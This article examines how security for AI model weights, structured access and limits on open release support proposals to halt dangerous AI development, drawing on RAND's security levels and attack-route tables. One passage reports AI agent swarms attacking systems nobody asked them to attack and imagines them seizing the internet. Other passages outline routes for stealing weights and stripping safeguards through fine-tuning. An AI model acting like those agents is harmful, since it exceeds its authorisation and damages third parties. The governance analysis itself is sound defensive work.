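# Security measures for limiting access to AI models and their role in halting plans

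## Models, weights and what a halt would stop

Security measures for limiting access to AI models control who can copy, run or alter a trained AI system. AI companies use them to protect trade secrets and to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile states. They also matter to proposals for a halt, which is a coordinated stop to, or strict limit on, developing or using AI systems judged dangerous. A ban on new development doesn't remove existing models, and anyone who obtains a copy can keep using it. A government that wants a halt therefore has to know who holds the existing dangerous models and whether those holders can stop them from spreading.

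### What a model consists of

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. An algorithm sets these weights during training, rather than engineers writing them by hand. When the model makes mistakes, the algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections until the model does better, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

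A model's weights are stored as a set of files. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights. The chip maker AMD (2026) puts its files at roughly 1.56 terabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Such files embody most of what a developer spends on data, research and computing, which is why *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting them. Someone who steals the weights gains, in RAND's words, "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", partly because developers often block harmful requests and answers with filters that are separate from the model and not included in a copy of its weights.

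A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and open-weight if anyone can download them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the common label "open source" usually does not fit open-weight models, because most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. It also stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release.

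### Training, post-training and inference

The stages of a model's life need very different amounts of compute (chips and computing time). Pre-training comes first and gives the model its general knowledge. The developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

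That many chips need as much electricity as a city. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware in November 2026. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and it warns that a site may run many jobs at once, so a single training run may not use the whole site. It finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

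Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it, is a far smaller job than training, because the weights no longer change and the chips process only the question and the answer rather than the whole set of training examples. The main hurdle is memory, since the chips must hold all the weights at once. Kimi K3, for example, uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks for each token (a word or a piece of one), but different tokens use different sub-networks, so all of them have to stay loaded. AMD nevertheless fitted the model onto one server with eight chips. It estimates that the weights, plus the working memory for a text of a million tokens, take up about 71% of the available memory. AMD checked the set-up on 1,319 school mathematics problems but published no figures for speed, so this is evidence only that one server can run the model.

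Both halves of this contrast need qualification. Some useful models are trained at smaller sites. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean government project's model with 688 billion weights, whose developers planned for about 70 days of pre-training on 512 chips. That is a tiny fraction of the number the leading companies use, but 64 times as many as AMD needed to run a model four times the size.

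Inference takes little compute only when few people use the model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate that all the inference a model performs over its lifetime generally comes within a factor of ten of its training compute. The two stay close because a developer whose running costs were far below its training costs could save money by training a smaller model and letting it compute longer over each answer. A thief with one server can therefore serve a small group, but serving a whole population still takes a data centre. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the very largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. For any given level of ability, the risk probably does not stay limited to those actors for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, reports that models small enough for consumer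 graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

Post-training is the further training of a model after pre-training and before use. A developer may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report* says this stage requires a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. It also finds that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pre-training, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Anyone who holds the weights can also do post-training, and can use it to remove the safeguards that the developer trained in.

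### Four ways to gain access to a model's abilities

Holding the weights gives the most complete access. The holder can run the model without anyone watching, change it and pass it on. Outsiders get weights by stealing them, receiving them from an insider, or downloading them after the developer publishes them. To prevent theft, the defender has to secure the stored files, limit how fast data can leave the building and limit what any one employee can do. These measures don't help once the developer publishes the weights, so the only real control over publication is the decision whether to publish.

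Using a model through an online service gives a person much less access than having its weights. The developer runs the model on its own machines, sees the requests, and can refuse some of them or close an account. The developer must control who may use the service and for what. Keeping the weights private and admitting only chosen users to a controlled service is called structured access.

A user of such a service can also collect the model's answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and it can transfer some of the original model's abilities without any file leaving the developer's servers. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it needs an existing model to learn from, but it does spread that model's abilities. The defence is again to run the service carefully, in this case by watching for accounts that collect answers for training.

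The remaining way is to rebuild the model from knowledge of the method, without access to the original. In a later report, RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Someone who has them still needs chips and data, but the number of chips needed falls over time. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate holds, a model that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years over the same training time. Controls on staff and on the spread of training methods can slow this route, but they cannot stop other researchers from finding the same techniques independently.

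### Where things stand in December 2026

The strongest models are closed, and some are not available to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of a model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, the best it had released, and had no plans to release it. OpenAI was then slowing the release of its Astra model, which has since come out, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The best open-weight models are some months behind. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its general capability index. In October, it put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the leading open model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own set of 70 cyber tasks and found two leading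 open models level with closed ones released four and five months earlier. Its 2025 tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. These figures come from different tests, so they do not conflict. They all measure the gap to released closed models, and the gap to models that companies keep in-house is probably longer.

### What a halt would stop

The word "halt" covers several different restrictions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three capacities an authority might need: restricting training, post-training and inference.

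A restriction on training keeps stronger models from being created. It usually caps the compute a developer may put into one model, and it relies on the fact that very large training runs need very large sites, which are hard to hide. A restriction on post-training stops the holder of an existing model from adding abilities or removing safeguards. This is harder to enforce through chips because post-training takes much less compute. A restriction on inference limits what anyone may do with a finished model. Barnett and colleagues worry that people could misuse the model, or that it could carry out AI research with nobody properly in control of it, which could produce the advances the halt was meant to prevent.

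Whether to limit training or inference first depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If none does, a limit on training may be enough. Barnett and colleagues argue that once one exists, governance has to concentrate on inference, and rules about training lose much of their relevance. Existing law mostly focuses on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act are based on the compute used to train a model. These thresholds don't account for the extra ability a developer can get from the same weights by sampling many answers or letting the model reason for longer, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run.

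Inference is also where uncontrolled copies of the weights weaken a halt most. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a gigawatt data centre but a much poorer chance of finding a single server with eight chips, and once the weights have spread, any number of such servers could run the model. Limits on inference are therefore realistic only while few people hold the weights.

Halts also differ in whom they bind. A single company can pause on its own, but it may pause less than it seems to. For example, Anthropic has decided to keep its stronger model in-house, which it describes as ordinary practice with exploratory models, not as a pause. The decision blocks inference by outsiders, but staff still use the model for coding and generating data, and Axios reports that Anthropic is not slowing development broadly. Even a company that stopped all three activities would bind only itself, and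 somebody might still steal the weights on its servers.

A national restriction legally binds every developer in one country, but developers elsewhere may continue, and the restriction does not cover a model that leaks abroad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation where Barnett and colleagues work, discusses this case in its *Summary* of the paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. MIRI thinks a short domestic pause could make sense for the United States if the government were confident that other powers' technology did not yet pose a threat and used the pause as leverage for a global one. It considers an international pause safer and politically more viable.

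An international agreement has to do more than the other two. The parties must specify which activities they permit and prohibit, decide how to verify compliance, and settle what happens after a violation. Building all this could take years, so MIRI separates the "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would make a halt possible, from the halt itself. Countries could build the infrastructure before they agree on whether to use it. MIRI advocates a global halt as the only sufficient response to the present situation, but the distinction is also useful to people who reject that view. MIRI also separates a short pause, which deals with an acute danger, from a long-term moratorium, which would have to be global and enforceable and cover every dangerous AI activity. Many other uses of AI, such as narrow systems for problems in biology and medicine, would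 probably remain legal.

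## Why most plans for a halt depend on restricting access to models

A halt on training leaves existing models in place, and nobody can take back a copy that someone else is secretly running or training further. Supporters of a halt conclude that control over models must come before control over chips, or at the same time. Most detailed plans rely on this reasoning, some only implicitly, and some parts of it are much better supported than others.

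### Testing the argument

Existing models are a problem for a halt only if some of them are dangerous, and under some schemes at least one will be. In *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for leading AI developers, a pause begins when tests reveal dangerous capabilities in one developer's model. The other developers learn of the discovery, pause related work too, and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. When such a pause begins, the dangerous model is already on a company's servers, and its competitors know it.

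Today's models may be close to that point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked machines. His forecast may be wrong, but a government planning a halt can't assume that the models it inherits will be harmless.

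A copied model can run unseen on a single server, as AMD's test suggests, and further training needs only a moderate amount of compute. One copy is enough for someone who wants a model's help in making a weapon, but running thousands of copies to do AI research takes many more chips, which are harder to hide. A leak to a criminal group therefore mostly raises the danger of misuse, while a leak to a state with its own data centres could also restart the progress that the halt was meant to stop.

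Recalling a stolen copy of a model is close to impossible, because a government could demand that the thief delete the files but could not confirm that no duplicate remained. Barnett and colleagues think authorities could fairly easily shut down a model confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers.

A halt also makes a stolen model more valuable, because the model stays among the most capable for as long as the halt lasts instead of being overtaken within months. A spy agency that expects a halt therefore has a strong reason to steal the best available model beforehand, so the defences need to be ready before the halt is announced.

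The conclusion about order is the weakest part of the argument. If an authority watched every large group of chips, there would be few places to run leaked weights at scale. And perfect security for one company's weights would not stop another company from training an equally dangerous model. Barnett and colleagues also want international tracking of AI chips to begin soon, because it too gets harder with delay. The difference is that a government that starts counting chips late can still find many of them, at a higher cost, but it can't get leaked weights back.

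Poor model security also makes chip control more intrusive. Barnett and colleagues hope that a monitoring regime could leave consumer computers alone, but they add that this may not work if sufficiently advanced models have already spread. They class monitoring of consumer computers among the least developed measures they consider. If a country neglects the security of its models, chip controls could still do some good after a leak, but the country may have to inspect its citizens' gaming computers to enforce them. This is probably the best reason to start securing models early.

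### How Barnett and colleagues assessed the plans

The claim that most plans depend on restricting access comes from a July 2025 workshop paper by Barnett and colleagues. They listed 35 possible interventions in six groups: locating chips, controlling chip manufacture, monitoring compute, monitoring developers by other means, limiting proliferation, and overseeing research. For each of five plans, they judged whether each intervention was required, possibly required, or merely helpful. For the three plans that were other people's, they worked out what the plan had to achieve, checked whether its text mentioned the intervention, and considered whether it relied on the intervention without mentioning it.

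They also graded how ready the technology was. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists or that important aspects are still undefined. Their six measures against proliferation received these grades:

| Measure | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight security | Prevents theft and leaks of the weights | Medium |
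| Algorithmic secret security | Keeps algorithmic insights from spreading | Medium |
| Structured access | Gives a limited set of users controlled use of a model | High |
| Limits on open release | Stop developers from publishing high-risk models | High |
| Hardware-specific models | Make leaked weights hard to run without particular chips | Low |
| Non-fine-tunable models | Stop holders from unlocking dangerous abilities by further training | Low |

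The grades cover only the technology. A developer can keep its weights private with existing technology, but a government may find it politically very hard to make every developer do so, particularly when some of the leading open-weight companies are in another country. The two measures with low grades are the ones that would limit the harm after the weights got out. A halt that began soon could not rely on either, so it would depend almost entirely on preventing the leak.

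Barnett and colleagues conclude that most of the plans depend on limiting access to models, through security and restrictions on open release, because proliferation could make models impossible to control. They also find that every plan needs substantial control over compute in addition to model security, through chip tracking, monitoring of data centres or limits on manufacturing.

This assessment is expert judgement at a fairly early stage. It covers only five plans, two of them the reviewers' own, and the people who wrote the other three have not necessarily endorsed it. Barnett and colleagues describe their ideas as preliminary and hope others will build on them. Looking at what each plan would have to do makes their conclusion more convincing.

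### What each plan needs from model security

One of Barnett and colleagues' plans, Last-minute Wake-up, assumes that world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency, then monitor compute worldwide and either switch chips off completely or allow only verified uses. They would also strictly limit training, ban research into better algorithms, and possibly restrict the inference and post-training of existing models.

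This plan needs model security more than any other plan does, because the dangerous models already exist when it starts. It is meant for a world that failed to prepare, yet it relies on internal security at AI companies, which takes significant effort to build. If the companies have not built that security for their own reasons before the emergency, leaders who act at the last minute may find that the models have already spread.

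*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in 2024, proposes that governments act much earlier. It combines immediate national measures with an international treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, for two decades. Developers above certain compute thresholds would need a licence and would have to justify the safety of their systems. Some capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to improve itself, would be illegal.

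A licence binds only the developer who holds it. Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights can use them without submitting a safety justification. Model security keeps the number of parties with the weights small enough for a licensing authority to know them all. This is demanding because the plan lasts twenty years, and a single leak of a dangerous model at any time in that period would put it beyond the licensing system.

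MIRI's technical governance team has since drafted a full agreement between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. This is more attractive to the public than a general shutdown, but somebody has to decide which current models are safe. Models judged safe could stay in wide use, but the rest would have to remain secured, and a company's unreleased models are the most likely to fail the test. The parties would also need some confidence in one another's security, because a leak in one country would expose all of them.

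*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), relies on threats instead of a treaty. States would deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This works only against opponents with large projects to lose, not against a terrorist group running a stolen model on a rented server. The plan therefore adds measures against proliferation to rogue actors, modelled on controls for weapons of mass destruction. These explicitly include security for weights and algorithmic secrets, as well as export controls on hardware.

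Security and deterrence conflict in this plan. To deter a rival, a state needs to know roughly how far the rival's project has come and have some means of damaging it. Defences that keep out a foreign intelligence service also make a project harder to watch and sabotage. The plan can still work if the defences stop terrorists and criminals but not the most capable states. A company that protected its weights against everyone would undermine the deterrent.

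In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control of the overall pace. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones.

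Amodei's proposal includes model security to address the worry that the American lead will shrink if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his plan to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, a block on remote Chinese use of data centres, strong security for weights and algorithmic secrets, and a crackdown on distillation. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed rules requiring leading developers to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test their defences regularly, and report distillation attacks to a government agency.

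A waiting period would cause only a short delay, so one theft could cancel it. Lifland (2026) modelled such a period in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain. Even so, a rival that stole a model several months ahead of its own would immediately gain more than the United States had given up by waiting.

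Two companies have already changed their schedules partly for security. OpenAI slowed model training in August 2026, according to iTnews' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security*, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the decision to the Hugging Face incident and the possible cyber abilities of its Astra model. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. In Lifland's model, such a postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The value of the postponement therefore depends mostly on how much better Anthropic protects the weights by January.

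### When a halt needs less model security

Barnett and colleagues' other plan, the Chip Production Moratorium, depends much less on restricting access to models. It would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. Only dozens of factories make advanced chips, and they are expensive, large and fragile, so rival states could easily verify that production had stopped. Unlike a treaty, the moratorium might even be imposed by one state alone as a last resort. If the chips needed for dangerous AI do not exist yet, nobody can train a dangerous model, so there is no such model to steal. Barnett and colleagues think the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research.

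Whether a moratorium would require model security depends on when it starts. In July 2025, the world's AI compute was forecast to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. At that rate, the stock is now about five times what it was then. If today's models or their immediate successors are dangerous, the chips to run them are already in place and a moratorium would not remove them, so it would require model security much as the other plans do.

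Expecting a delay of decades also looks optimistic if research continues freely, because better algorithms would keep getting more out of existing chips. Progress would presumably slow once researchers could no longer get more chips for their experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

Strict control over all large compute can also replace part of model security. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre (2025), comes closest to this. It would prevent AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than humans, mainly by building limits into chips so that an authority could check or restrict how much computation goes into a system. Developers of systems with those qualities would also face heavier legal liability. If no powerful chip could run unapproved work, a stolen model would be of little use to anyone who needed many chips.

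Such chips are a long way off. Barnett and colleagues give low readiness grades to both hardware-enabled monitoring and the means of verifying that new chips contain the right mechanism. Chips sold before the mechanism is ready would lack it, so until controlled chips have replaced most of the old ones, a government following this plan would still have to keep dangerous weights away from people with unmonitored hardware.

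An advantage in compute offers a cruder kind of protection. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can slow its research without losing its lead because its main advantage over China is in compute. It has about nine times as much AI compute, which amounts to a lead of several years, but is only a few months ahead in research. On those figures, a Chinese developer that stole the best American model could run far fewer copies of it than American developers could, so the theft would do less damage than a comparison of the models alone suggests. But the advantage doesn't protect against misuse that needs only a few copies, and it weakens if China can rent compute abroad.

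Chip controls alone also leave other routes open. One is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers and so does not need the chips that produced them. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic asked for tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and gains from restrictions on them, so its estimate of the damage deserves some caution, although the mechanism is real.

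### Objections

Better security may help a leading developer to race. A company gains little lasting advantage from rushing ahead if rivals can steal each new model, so protecting its weights gives it more reason to rush. Security also brings secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to learn what a company has built. Critics of Anthropic already doubt its intentions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company proposing to slow the race is currently winning it and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety is also a race to superintelligence, and that it draws other companies into both. In November, ABC News reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating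 AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

The usual argument is that a developer needs a lead in order to slow down safely. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that the theft of an automated AI researcher would wipe out America's advantage at the worst moment and leave its companies no time to work on safety. Harjas says these companies should not advance the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. The paper cites a break-in at OpenAI in July, when the security start-up Hacktron took control of two employee accounts. Taking over accounts is not the same as copying model weights, so the break-in does not show that a state could easily steal them, but it gives little reason to think OpenAI was ready for a state's best hackers.

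Harjas's reply is incomplete, since a lead makes it possible to slow down but doesn't compel anyone to do so. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a better answer, which is that American progress speeds up Chinese progress because Chinese companies can distil or steal what American companies make. Weak security therefore speeds up everyone, including the rivals whose progress then becomes the excuse for going faster. Strong security breaks that link but still leaves the leader free to race alone, so a government has to pair it with binding limits and with inspectors who can see inside the company. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would meet part of this need, provided the company cannot choose or dismiss them.

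Some rules for slowing AI development also weaken security. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as a first step, a temporary pause in which companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers. That would stop training but also produce many more answers for a rival to collect and train on. Another of their options would reserve perhaps a quarter of each company's compute for safety research and require the company to publish nearly all the code and results. Publication lets outsiders check that the work really is safety research, but it may also spread techniques that make models more capable. Whoever writes the exceptions to the rule will need to know which techniques to withhold.

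Concentration of power is a more serious objection. Restricting access leaves the strongest models with a handful of companies and the governments that supervise them, and a halt could preserve that arrangement for years. Barnett and colleagues list concentration of power among the dangers a halt should prevent, including the risk that a government could use AI to make its rule permanent. They also concede that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. Other countries have noticed that a halt would favor those already in the lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States will have to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual agreement.

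Publishing the weights would be a poor way to spread the benefits of AI. It would help those with large data centres most, since they can run the most copies, and it would give up any chance of a halt that covers the published model. Governments could instead guarantee other countries the use of safe models through a controlled service, or put the strongest models under joint supervision. These arrangements would ease the problem but not remove it, because whoever controls the servers could still cut off everyone else, and countries that depend on a foreign service know this. Anyone who thinks this power is more dangerous than the models themselves has a consistent reason to oppose restricted access, however good the security is.

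Any restriction may be temporary, because the compute needed to train a given model is falling. At the historical rate of decline, a model that takes 80,000 chips to train today would need about 500 in roughly five years. A developer could hide 500 chips far more easily and would have no reason to steal the weights. Securing the weights would not prevent this, and a ban on research into more efficient algorithms could at best slow the decline.

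A temporary restriction may still be worthwhile, depending on how much time the safety work needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Five years of effective restriction would be more than enough for that. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an agreement with China because the American lead is much too short. If so, the weights would need protection throughout, and chip controls would have to become stricter as rebuilding a dangerous model came to require fewer chips.

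## Deciding which models to protect, and against whom

Strong protection for a model's weights is expensive and hinders the people who work with them, so no company can give it to every model. Anyone planning a halt has to choose which models count as dangerous and which attackers the defences must stop. They have to make both choices early, because the strongest defences may take years to build.

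### Testing a model or counting its compute

A rule can identify dangerous models by their abilities or by the compute used to make them. Under a capability threshold, a model gets stronger protection if testers find that it can do something that could lead to great harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Several AI companies use such thresholds in their safety policies. In a framework for legislation, Anthropic (2026) proposed that leading developers test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency that could act on the results.

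Compute thresholds classify models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once the count passes 10²⁵. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that an authority can demand protection before the model exists, because the developer can estimate the count from the number of chips and the planned weeks of training. An inspector can also check the figure against chip and electricity records without access to the model.

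Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, so dangerous weights may sit on poorly guarded servers until the results arrive. The results may also understate what the model can do, because a thief with more time, better tools or some post-training may draw out abilities that the testers missed. When it published its risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

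Deciding which models to protect is hard partly because strong models now score near the top of many tests, so those tests cannot show how much further the models' abilities go. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research. A list of dangers written in advance can also easily leave out an important one. The commentary points out that offensive hacking is not among the four threats in Anthropic's safety policy and has no threshold of its own, although hacking incidents account for more of the changes in the company's latest risk report than anything else.

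A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. Even if each of the 512 chips used for the South Korean model A.X K2 carried out a thousand trillion useful operations every second for the planned 70 days, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Nothing suggests that A.X K2 is dangerous, but a dangerous model trained at that scale would also be below the threshold. This problem grows as the compute needed for a given ability falls. The count of training operations also barely reflects what distillation or longer reasoning can add to a model's abilities.

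The opposite error is to protect a large model that turns out to be harmless, perhaps because its developer trained it inefficiently or for a narrow purpose. That mistake costs money and slows research, but unlike a leak, it can be reversed. An authority should therefore accept many false alarms. RAND suggests that developers could protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied its stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed that standard, but could not rule it out.

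The two kinds of threshold work best in sequence. The authority can use expected compute to decide which models get strong protection from the first day of training, then use tests to decide which of them may have less. It also needs the power to extend protection to a model below the compute threshold when test results, or the model's descent from a protected one, raise concern.

### Unreleased, unfinished and modified versions

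A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would miss some of the most capable ones, such as Model 2, the stronger model that Anthropic keeps in-house. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Model 2 is one of two successors to Mythos 5 that Anthropic had developed by August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses it alongside the released Mythos 5, so at least one developer already treats an unreleased model as a source of risk, and a halt would have to require all developers to do the same.

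Unfinished models need protection as well. Training takes weeks and chips fail, so developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from late in pre-training has most of the finished model's knowledge but usually none of its trained refusals, which developers add in post-training. A thief who took it instead of the finished model would lose little and would have fewer safeguards to remove.

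Product names are a poor guide to which models need protection. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, Claude Fable 5, which the company released generally, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which it offers only by invitation, but different filters. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have those of Mythos 5.

Companies also make fine-tuned copies for particular tasks and compressed copies that run on fewer chips. Both kinds keep most of the original's abilities, and a fine-tuned copy may have new ones. A sensible default is for every copy to keep the original's protection until tests show that the copy no longer needs it. Even then, the authority should be cautious, because further training can often bring back an ability that fine-tuning seemed to remove.

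Checking each place where people use weights helps to find all these versions. RAND considers five: the systems that train the model, the research environment where staff fine-tune and study it, the company's internal services, the public online service, and the premises of any outside organisation that runs its own copy. A company that guards its public service well but lets researchers keep copies on a loosely managed cluster has protected only some of its weights.

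### RAND's attackers and security levels

The usual reference for deciding which attackers to defend against is the scale in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the money, skill, staff and existing access behind them. Each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it. RAND then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a system at each level should withstand.

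| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
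| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, some able to run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best cyber institutions (OC5) | The most capable states, in a handful of operations |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, but that at SL5 one can only "plausibly" claim to thwart most of them. The classes are thresholds on a continuous range, and they describe operations rather than organisations. The same intelligence agency may run a routine operation against one company and a top-priority one against another. A planner therefore has to consider how much a state would want a particular model, as well as how skilled the state's hackers are.

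The choice also depends on what the attacker could do with the weights. SL3 may be enough for a model that is dangerous mainly in criminals' hands, if it would add little to a state's existing abilities. A model that could restart AI research in a state's own data centres needs at least SL4. The scale mostly assumes a foreign government that works in secret. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries where the intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. An international halt has to account for this, because a government that signed the agreement could still seize a model from a company within its borders.

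RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine groups:

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a hidden weakness in the login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less well-guarded copy of the weights |
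| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distilling the model from its answers |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing staff |

The vast majority of these routes have precedents. RAND included a route if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public. Strong defenses against one group of routes do not make up for weak defenses against another, since excellent software security is no help against a bribed technician. A company's security level therefore depends on its weakest area, and its security budget is a poor guide to that level.

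### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff from leading AI companies, government specialists and experts on insider threats. It asked them how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then showed them provisional scores, collected corrections and held workshops to debate the scores in person. The final scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, not a calculated average, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND set aside opinions when known cases contradicted them.

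A score describes the chance that a single operation could use the route successfully against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. Success means real progress towards stealing the weights, even if the theft isn't completed. These scores largely determined the levels, because a measure against a route first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only defended itself against criminals may never have considered them.

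The scores are most reliable for ordinary hacking by weaker attackers, where the experts largely agreed. The experts disagreed much more about state attackers and about spying, physical access and supply chains, and nearly all were unsure about AI-specific routes of attack. RAND thinks the scores may well be too low, partly because most of the state operations its government contacts knew about never became public.

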